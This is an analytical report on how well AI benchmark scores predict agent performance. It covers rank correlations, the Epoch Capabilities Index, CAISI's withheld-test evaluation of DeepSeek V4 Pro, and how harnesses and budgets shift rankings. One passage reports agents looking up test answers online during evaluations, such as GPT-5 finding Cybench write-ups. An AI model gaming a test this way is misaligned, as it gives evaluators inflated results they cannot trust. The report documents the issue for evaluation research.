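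Ndzomga recommends keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. A task that all agents pass or all agents fail can't separate them. In the standard statistical model of tests, the information from a task with pass rate *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%. The 30% to 70% rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks and kept the average rank correlation at about 0.94. It didn't work on the eighth, SciCode, which had only four tasks in that range. Using only the hardest tasks gave a correlation of 0.64, so a new benchmark that nearly every agent fails may rank agents badly.

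Some of this agreement is automatic, because the selected tasks also count towards the full score. On Terminal-Bench, 39 tasks picked at random out of 89 reproduced the ranking of 101 agents with a correlation of 0.98, as high as the 39 mid-range tasks achieved.

### The general factor and the Claude exception

Epoch AI found its general factor through principal component analysis, which computes the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the first sum, all the weights were positive and the largest were between 0.19 and 0.30, so no single benchmark dominated.

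Epoch AI ran the same analysis on random data of the same shape to see how much of this could be noise. The first component was far larger than anything in the random data, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. However, the table of scores had many gaps, which Epoch AI filled with estimates based on similar models. This may have made the scores look more uniform than they are.

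The second component's largest positive weights were on The Agent Company, a simulated office (0.42); OSUniverse and OSWorld, which test computer use (0.37 and 0.35); and an environment built on the factory game Factorio (0.33). Its largest negative weights were on a video test (−0.35), a visual physics test (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Two models could therefore have equal general ability and still differ as agents.

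The component was only borderline, but later results are consistent with it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software engineering than their overall scores would suggest. The shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since it was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

The difference can change which model ranks first. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A company that chose a programming agent by overall score would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

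### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

Those scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. They include both static and agentic tests, and models get more credit for doing well on harder ones.

The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is borrowed from educational testing. If a model has capability *C* and a benchmark has difficulty *D* and slope *α*, the expected score is

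1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

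Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the table of scores. To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustment to a common range. The units are arbitrary: Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. (Epoch also uses the index to estimate how many months one group of models trails another.)

The index is an odds scale, in which each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark by exp(*α*). A two-point lead multiplies them by about 1.5 on ARC-AGI and 1.2 on WeirdML. For models scoring near 50%, that is a gap of about ten percentage points on ARC-AGI and four on WeirdML. Like any conversion to odds, the index can't show a difference that none of the tests measured.

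Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared an early version of the index with METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent can complete at a given success rate. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers were co-authors. The team fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where the *R*² was 0.85. GPQA alone, a purely static test, reached 0.75, and the median for individual benchmarks was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. SWE-bench Verified had a negative *R*², even though it is an agentic benchmark.

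According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index came out. At that rate, a two-point lead would correspond to tasks about a third longer. Defenders of benchmarks can fairly answer the complaint about compression by pointing out that a reader who knows the conversion can translate a small gap in the index into a meaningful gap in task length.

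### Rankings that did not transfer

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that leaderboards should rank agents partly by predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts results on tasks or in settings outside the test. They measure it as the correlation between the ranking on a test and the ranking on new tasks.

Their main evidence comes from a 2025 competition in which 149 teams entered agents for industrial maintenance. Teams could see their position on a public leaderboard, and the organisers then ran a hidden evaluation. The correlation between the public and hidden rankings was 0.69 across 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 across 13 teams in the execution track.

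The second figure is very uncertain because there were so few teams. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues call it suggestive only. The planning result is firmer, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.87. Planning scores also fell by an average of 11.3 points on the hidden tasks, and the 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so many were tied in the public ranking. Both evaluations tested agents, so the result is evidence about whether an agentic ranking transfers to new tasks, but it is little evidence about whether scores on exam questions predict agent performance.

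Patel and colleagues also cite a comparison of six agentic benchmarks whose rank correlations with one another ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. They describe an agent that passed 84.1% of tasks about bearings and 42.7% of similar tasks about motors. Even a large drop for one agent doesn't show that the order of agents would change.

Patel and colleagues propose three tests of increasing difficulty. The first holds back some tasks at random. The second ranks agents on some types of equipment, such as chillers, and checks the ranking on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The third rewords the tasks, renames the machines or adds irrelevant details. They would count a correlation of 0.85 or higher on at least two of the three tests as evidence against their position. They have specified a pilot study but have not run it, so the paper is a proposal with some supporting evidence. They have not settled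 the weights for their suggested ranking score.

### Why both sides can be right

A correlation depends on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI warns that this affects its own figures, because METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. But buyers usually choose between models released a few months apart.

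Statisticians call the effect range restriction. Suppose a static score *x* and an agentic score *y* have correlation *r* across all models, and scale both so that their standard deviation is 1. Then *y* = *rx* + error, and the error has variance 1 − *r*². Now keep only the leading models, whose static scores have a standard deviation of *u* instead of 1. The part of *y* that *x* predicts has shrunk, but the error hasn't. The new correlation is

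*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

| Correlation across all models | Leading models with half the spread | Leading models with one fifth of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the static test puts about 90% of pairs in the right order when the correlation is 0.95. When the correlation is 0.52, it puts about 67% in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the test is the same and its errors are no larger.

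One fifth is realistic because, on the original scale that Ho and colleagues used, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 were about 1.05 units apart. An *R*² of 0.85 is a correlation of 0.92, which the formula reduces to about 0.43 for a group that narrow. This estimate is rough because it compares ranges instead of standard deviations and assumes that errors are as large among the best models as among the rest.

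The top scores on the index are still close together. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. Fable 5.1 had gained two points since Lee's comparison, when it trailed GPT-6 Astra by two points. Epoch recalculates all scores when new results arrive, so small leads can appear or vanish without any change in the models.

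Static scores therefore separate strong agents from weak ones, as defenders of benchmarks argue, but critics are right that they are much less useful for identifying the best of the top few. PACE is the best evidence that this weakness can be reduced. Using questions chosen for the purpose, it reached an average correlation of 0.81 among leading models. It did worst on SWE-bench Verified.

Ranking two almost equal models in the wrong order is harmless if they would also perform almost equally in use, but small differences in accuracy can grow over long tasks. Researchers have to measure the agents on long tasks to find out whether these differences grow, because a low correlation between static and agent scores among the leading models isn't enough to tell.

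### Predicting another benchmark is not predicting deployment

All these studies use one test to predict another. The agentic benchmarks in PACE have fixed tasks and automatic scoring, and METR's time horizon also comes from a prepared set of tasks. Scores on tests with clear instructions and checkable answers could correlate closely with each other and still be poor predictors of performance on work that has neither. A hidden test doesn't solve this problem, since it can have the same artificial features as the public one.

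Patel and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own proposal. They have no data linking their criteria to outcomes in real use, such as how often operators override an agent or how many false alarms it raises.

A ranking also can't show whether the best model is good enough for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index may still have been right to rank those two above the other four. Checking that properly would require results from many models doing the same real jobs, which none of these correlation studies has.

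## Withheld tests: how gaps change when developers cannot see the questions

The correlation studies mostly take scores at face value. But a developer can raise a model's score by more than the model improves at the work the test represents. If some developers do this more than others, their models will look closer to the leaders in a public ranking than they are. Evaluators can check for this by writing new tests and keeping the questions private.

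### Four ways a public score can outrun ability

Contamination is the most familiar way for a benchmark score to overstate a model's ability. Once a benchmark's questions are online, copies end up in the web pages and code that developers collect for training, even if no one intends to cheat, and the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its tasks are real bugs that have already been fixed, and the repaired code is public.

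An agent with internet access can also find the answer during the test. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, searched its own logs for such cases. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the solution in an online write-up three times, and OpenAI's o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up a newer version of the code in two of 498 tasks. Successful lookups were rare, and evaluators can prevent them by cutting off internet access. But unlike contamination, they can inflate scores on tasks newer than the model.

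A developer can keep the questions out of the training data and still train for the test. Models learn much of their skill as agents through reinforcement learning, where they attempt practice tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can raise public scores by building practice environments that closely mimic a benchmark's tasks. The model does get better at those tasks, so the score misleads only if the improvement doesn't carry over to other work. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the team's own combination of four agentic benchmarks. The researchers still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it.

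Selective reporting can make a model look better without any training. Suppose two models are equally good, so that each benchmark result is a coin toss between them. A developer who runs 20 benchmarks will see its model win about ten, and can publish only those.

Withholding the questions prevents contamination as long as they stay secret, but developers can still train on tasks of the same kind. An outside evaluator prevents selective reporting by choosing the tests and committing to them before seeing any results.

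### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) concluded that it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek itself had said that V4 Pro fell short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Horowitz in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

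CAISI committed in advance to nine benchmarks in five domains. It ran V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled, using DeepSeek's recommended settings and the longest reasoning mode. It checked this set-up for faults by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA.

Three of the benchmarks were agentic: PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, the agent must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. The score is the percentage of hidden checks that the new version passes. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges.

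Every model ran in the same simple harness. The budget was one million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a follow-up on another Chinese model, defines the weighting:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Total input is much larger than unique input because an agent rereads its growing record at every turn. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 unique input tokens, but processes 10 million input tokens in total. It uses 200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 515,000 weighted tokens, slightly more than the SWE-bench Verified budget.

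The table gives the results in percent, except for the combined score in the last row.

| Benchmark | Format | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Agentic | Public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Agentic | Withheld | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Agentic | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (partly estimated) |
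| ARC-AGI-2 | Static | Withheld | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Static | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Static | Public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Static | Public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Static | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Static | Public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Combined score | | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

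GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between these gaps, because the standard errors in CAISI's follow-up put the PortBench gap between about 22 and 46 points. The gap on the hacking challenges is less certain because CAISI had V4 Pro's results for only some of them and used a statistical model to estimate the rest.

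### What a gap of 460 points means

The combined scores come from item response theory, the method from educational testing that Epoch AI adapted for its Capabilities Index. CAISI treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Unlike Epoch AI's version, this formula has no slope, and CAISI applied it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. The odds of success are e^(θ − δ), so dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels δ and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The formula therefore assumes that the ratio of two models' odds is the same on every task, easy or hard.

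CAISI scaled the scores so that every 200 points triple the odds of completing a task. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or roughly 12. The factor of three is rounded, and in its follow-up CAISI equates 400 points with ten times the odds, which gives 14. Allowing for the margin of error on both scores, the range is about 10 to 16. GPT-5.5 should complete a task about 93% of the time if V4 Pro completes it half the time, and about 58% of the time if V4 Pro completes it 10% of the time.

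None of the unsaturated benchmarks shows a difference that large. GPT-5.5's odds were about 4.5 times V4 Pro's on PortBench and 1.5 times on SWE-bench Verified. This is partly because each score averages easy and hard tasks. For example, if the weaker model's chances on three tasks are 99%, 50% and 1%, its average is 50%. A model with 12 times those odds on every task would have chances of 99.9%, 92% and 11%, for an average of about 68%, which is only about twice the weaker model's odds. Averaging alone can therefore shrink the gap between two models, even on a test that is neither saturated nor contaminated.

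Another reason is that a single measure of ability describes V4 Pro poorly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that a model that fails easy items while passing much harder ones has a surprising pattern of results, even if its final score is ordinary. V4 Pro's results are similarly uneven. It tied with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but trailed far behind it on PortBench.

When results are this uneven, the combined score depends heavily on the weights. CAISI weighted each domain equally and split that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. V4 Pro took one test in cybersecurity and one in abstract reasoning, and PortBench was one of two in software engineering, so these three tests, which had the largest gaps, carried about half the total weight. Lambert (2026) warns in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that an average can completely hide a single outlier.

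The method may also suit AI data less well than exam data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers and far more questions than human exams, and that the models' abilities may fall into clusters. CAISI used 35 models for its estimates and chose the simplest version of the method partly because it predicted results well.

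### What V4 Pro cost to run

CAISI also compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was neither much worse on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison covered only tasks that both models solved, and it left out the two withheld tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, for technical reasons.

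Token prices explain why V4 Pro might cost less than GPT-5.4 mini for running an agent. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million tokens of output, against $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. For input stored from an earlier turn, DeepSeek charged $0.0145 per million tokens, about a fifth of OpenAI's $0.075. A run with 100,000 tokens of new input, 50,000 of output and 5 million of stored input would cost $0.42 with V4 Pro and $0.68 with GPT-5.4 mini. With only 1 million tokens of stored input, the two would cost nearly the same. DeepSeek's lower price for stored input saves more money the longer an agent works and rereads its record, provided that both models use similar numbers of tokens.

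### Withheld or agentic?

Sorting the nine tests by format and by secrecy gives GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro in percentage points:

| | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Static | FrontierScience 5, GPQA-Diamond 6, OTIS-AIME 3, PUMaC 0, SMT 3 | ARC-AGI-2 33 |
| Agentic | SWE-bench Verified 7, CTF-Archive-Diamond 39 | PortBench 34 |

Both withheld tests have large gaps, but so does CTF-Archive-Diamond, one of the two public agentic tests. Large gaps are not limited to agentic tests either, since ARC-AGI-2, one of the withheld tests, consists of abstract puzzles with no software environment. The public static tests have the smallest gaps, though GPT-5.5 scored 96% or more on the mathematics contests, so the gaps there could hardly have been large.

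The table has only two withheld tests, one of each format, so it can't show which distinction matters more. The two programming tests are the closest comparison, but they differ in task as well as secrecy. One involves fixing a bug in a large project, and the other involves rewriting a whole program. GSM1k was a cleaner design because its questions were matched to GSM8K's.

Contamination is a less convincing explanation for V4 Pro's drop because GPT-5.4 mini also trailed GPT-5.5 by only 8 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 37 on PortBench. OpenAI might have trained GPT-5.4 mini for the public test as much as DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, but a simpler explanation is that PortBench separates models more widely. If so, the public test made the gaps between models look smaller in general, and V4 Pro's wider gap on PortBench is weak evidence about DeepSeek's conduct.

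The order of two closed American models also reverses on PortBench. In CAISI's follow-up, Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified (87% to 81%) but lower on PortBench (61% to 78%). Both differences are more than twice their standard error.

Other evaluations support the idea that the agentic format matters in its own right. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, in November 2025, GPT-5 led by half a point on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 3 points on GPQA. Its lead was larger on the agentic tests, at 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 34 on Cybench. All four tests are public. GPT-5 was unusually good at Cybench, where Claude Opus 4 was only 7 points ahead of Kimi. The length of the task may matter too. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes results from the UK's AI Security Institute in which GLM-5.2 was about four months behind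 the best closed models on narrow hacking skills. On a simulated attack that chains many such skills together, it only got as far as a model almost seven months older.

The gap between Kimi K3 and leading models depends heavily on the task, and a withheld test doesn't always produce a large one. On ExploitBench, a public agentic test, models try to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. But in a company blog post, Gradient cites tests by the firm Vals in which Kimi K3 scored 71.6% at extracting answers from 200-page credit agreements and Claude Fable 5 scored 71.8%. Vals used private data and the same harness for both models.

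### The 17-benchmark study

A larger comparison, posted in 2026 on the online forum LessWrong, covered nine public and eight private benchmarks. It found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Most of the benchmarks in both groups are static, so the difference is unlikely to come from the agentic format.

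The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each one to when an open model did. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds that DeepSeek's R1 crossed on its release on 20 January 2025, so each of those crossings counts as a gap of 4.3 months. The study has about 110 such measurements. They show the age of the closed models that today's open models have matched, not how long the next catch-up will take.

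This method requires every important model to have taken every test, which is rarely the case. The researchers dropped a threshold if a missing model would probably have changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7 made those judgments, and the researchers sometimes overruled it, always to keep a measurement it had rejected. By their own audit, only six of the 17 benchmarks had a single independent tester who ran all the models under comparable conditions. The scores for GSM8K and MMLU, for example, came largely from developers' own reports.

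The first model to cross a threshold is also likely to have had some luck. If a benchmark's owner tests ten closed models near a threshold and two open ones, the luckiest closed model will tend to cross early, which lengthens the measured gap. The researchers acknowledged this bias but did not correct for it. The bias could explain part of the difference between public and private tests if private tests include fewer open models.

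The tests also differ in subject. Gaps were largest in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so we can't separate the effect of subject from the effect of secrecy from this study alone. Even so, eight private tests from several organisations are much better evidence than CAISI's two. The researchers speculate that the gap on real work is larger still, since developers also train on the kinds of task that appear in private tests.

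### Objections to withheld tests

Because PortBench's tasks are private, nobody outside CAISI could find out if it contained faulty checks or programs that happened to suit GPT-5.5. In May 2026 CAISI said that it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench, but outsiders would still need the tasks themselves to check them. The problem is less serious when separate organisations run separate private tests and get similar results, as in the LessWrong study. A public test such as ExploitBench can also show a large gap, and anyone can rerun it.

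CAISI belongs to the US government, which has an interest in the result. When its parent agency, NIST, announced a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's earlier models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts its finding of a widening gap with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap has stayed fairly constant. The comparison casts doubt on the widening, but both sources show an American lead. CAISI also published the cost results that favored DeepSeek. It fixed the tests in advance, so it could not pick them by their results, though an evaluator could still choose subjects in which American models were already known to be strong.

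Poor hosting can make an open model look weaker than it is. People who run private tests often avoid Chinese developers' own services, because using them could expose the questions. They use other hosts that promise not to keep the data, and those hosts sometimes run the model with subtle faults. This would lower open models' scores mainly on private tests, which is the pattern in the LessWrong study. The researchers there name hosting as a possible bias and recommend comparing several hosts. Poor hosting is a much weaker objection to CAISI's results, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and reproduced a published GPQA-Diamond score. However, matching that score doesn't rule out a fault that appears only in long agent runs.

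Some private tests were less private for developers of closed models. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and the owners of ARC-AGI-2 call its test set semi-private because some outside companies may have seen the tasks. Some of this exposure is unavoidable. CAISI can run an open model on its own servers, but to test GPT-5.5 it has to send the questions to an outside service. This matters only if a developer keeps the questions and trains on them, in which case closed models would score too high and the withheld tests would exaggerate their lead.

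### Closed and open models with similar scores

Nathan Lambert builds open models at the research institute Ai2 and promotes them publicly. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he writes that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores, and that benchmarks miss some of their qualities. He also thinks Chinese developers of open models focus slightly more on benchmark scores, because keeping up with the leaders helps them raise money and win users. This is a practitioner's judgment and he offers no measurements for it, but it deserves some weight because he is acknowledging a weakness in the kind of model he builds and promotes.

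CAISI's table allows a small test of Lambert's claim. The open model V4 Pro and the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 were within five points of each other on all six public tests for which CAISI had full results. On the withheld tests, Opus 4.6 led by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, as Lambert would expect. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini also had similar scores on most of the public tests, but V4 Pro led by 3 points on PortBench, well within the margin of error. The claim therefore holds for Opus 4.6 but not for GPT-5.4 mini, the smaller and cheaper of the two closed models.

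## Controlled comparisons: the same model with different software and budgets

CAISI gave every model the same simple harness, so its results can't show how much the harness affects scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were only 7 points apart on the same test.

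### How each part of a harness changes the score

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 practical tasks, such as cleaning sales data. A program checked the finished files and gave partial credit. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, averaged 65.1 out of 100 in a harness called OpenCode and 25.9 in one called Goose. One cause of the gap was that Qwen called tools that Goose doesn't have. It made 69 such calls in the Goose runs that the researchers inspected, nearly all of them to read files. Other models opened the text files through Goose's command line instead.

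More tools don't always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case at the software company Vercel in which an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after engineers cut its tools from 15 to two. But on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, an extra search tool raised scores by about two points.

Harnesses use context management to keep the model's input short enough for it to read. Shortening the input can remove misleading errors, but also facts the model needs. In 38 of 237 inspected runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the Nanobot harness replaced a tool's output with a notice before the model had read it. In one programming task, the model kept rereading small pieces of code and didn't write its first change until request 46.

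Memory stores decisions outside the context, and can be as simple as a plan in a file. On one recovery task, Qwen wrote down its plan by the eighth request in OpenCode and then carried it out. In Goose, it wrote no plan, and six required files were missing at the end. A wrong entry in memory can do lasting harm, much like the wrong record number in Serval's counting experiment.

Retrying a failed tool call helps if the fault is temporary, such as a busy server, but wastes money if the request itself was wrong. Checking the work catches some of the remaining errors. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed on three benchmarks, though part of that may be because easy tasks are also easy to check. A check can also miss an error. In the Hermes harness, GPT-5.6 Luna overlooked one of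 a participant's two valid documents and sent an unnecessary reminder. It didn't notice the omission when it later verified its files, because it checked only the files it had.

Stopping rules determine whether an agent can revise its work. Terminus-2, a harness built to run models from any developer, takes the model through planning, execution and completion in a fixed order. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code let the model go back and correct itself.

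### The harness effect beside the model effect

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved harness had retries, shorter context and simpler tools. The full harness also had checks at every step and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

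| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Each model ranks first in one column. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. Zhang and colleagues reported that the variance due to the harness was 7.8 times the variance due to the model. Variance squares the differences, so the typical spread due to the harness was only about 2.8 times the spread due to the model.

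The reversals are weak evidence, since half a point is one success in 200 attempts and no two models in the same column are more than five points apart. The evidence for the harness effect is much stronger, but the design favored a high ratio because the researchers chose models with similar leaderboard scores and deliberately chose very different harnesses.

Shi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with eight models and 54 benchmarks. They ran each model in Terminus-2 and in its developer's own harness. The estimated effect of the model spanned a range 5.2 times as wide as the effect of the harness. The harness effect was about 9 points, much the same as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but the models covered a wider range, from GPT-5-nano, a very small model, to Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of harness therefore matters little when a buyer compares a strong model with a weak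 one, but it can matter more than the model when the buyer compares two leading models.

In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in six of the seven harnesses, which is good evidence that a ranking can hold when the software changes. The order was less stable further down. DeepSeek-V4-Pro led Kimi-K3 by 8.7 points in Claude Code and trailed it by 2.9 in OpenClaw. First place also varied when Yao and colleagues counted only tasks completed in full. Five different models then led in at least one harness, including the small Qwen model, which led in two. Each combination of model and harness was run only once per task, so some of these narrow leads are probably luck.

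*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models' compliance with banking rules. One Qwen model was the most compliant when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to find the rules by searching (82.1%). Models ranked next to each other have overlapping margins of error in this test as well.

More tasks would reduce the luck but not the dependence on the harness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, express this with a formula from educational testing. The reliability of a ranking of models is

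*V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₜ/*n*ₜ + *V*ₕ/*n*ₕ + *V*ₑ/(*n*ₜ*n*ₕ)).

*V*ₘ is the variance in the models' lasting ability. *V*ₜ and *V*ₕ measure how much a model's advantage depends on the task and on the harness, *V*ₑ is the remaining noise, and *n*ₜ and *n*ₕ are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except *V*ₕ/*n*ₕ. If *V*ₕ is as large as *V*ₘ, the reliability of a test with one harness can't exceed 0.5, no matter how many tasks it has. With four harnesses, it can reach 0.8.

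Hardy and colleagues found that the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 on nine benchmarks. For Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, an infinite number of tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of fixed model-harness pairs had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. These estimates are rough because most benchmarks had results from only two harnesses. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. That result favors the general-ability view, since pooling would not help if differences between models did not persist across kinds of work.

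### Rankings at different budgets

Every test stops an agent at some limit on tokens, time, money or steps, and the limit can decide which model wins. With a limit of 150 turns in the Nanobot harness, GPT-5.6 Sol earned at least 80% of the credit on 149 of Yao and colleagues' 274 tasks, and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 134. But Sol made more than 40 requests on 85 tasks, and 51 of its 149 successes came from those long runs. If a limit of 40 requests had turned them into failures, Sol would have had 98 successes. Luna averaged 11 requests per task, so it would probably have lost few and finished ahead. (Sol might also have worked faster if it had known about the limit.)

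The unit of the budget also matters, because a limit on tokens favors strong models over cheap ones and a limit on dollars does the opposite. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the three strongest models used fewer tokens per attempt than the five weaker ones at every level of difficulty, but cost two to three times as much.

Time limits may lower weaker models' scores. On Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks that Shi and colleagues selected from 29 benchmarks, six weaker models ran out of time in 37% of attempts, compared with 19% for the three strongest. More time might narrow the gap in scores, unless the weaker models would have failed those tasks anyway.

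A larger budget can also fail to improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings for four models, and the higher setting was no more accurate in 21 of 36 comparisons. The most expensive run was more accurate than every cheaper option on only one of nine benchmarks. The models they tested are now old, but there is still reason to plot accuracy against cost.

### What a successful task costs

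The cost per successful task is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, or equivalently, the total bill for a batch of tasks divided by the number completed. The harness alone can change this cost severalfold. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.03 per fully completed task in OpenClaw and $3.82 in Nanobot.

Failures cost more than the tokens they use, because someone has to find them and clear them up. For every success there are (1 − *p*)/*p* failures. If each failure costs *f* to deal with, the full cost per success is

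*c*/*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

Checking each success adds the same amount for every model, so it doesn't affect the comparison. CAISI's cost comparison leaves out the second term because it counted only solved tasks.

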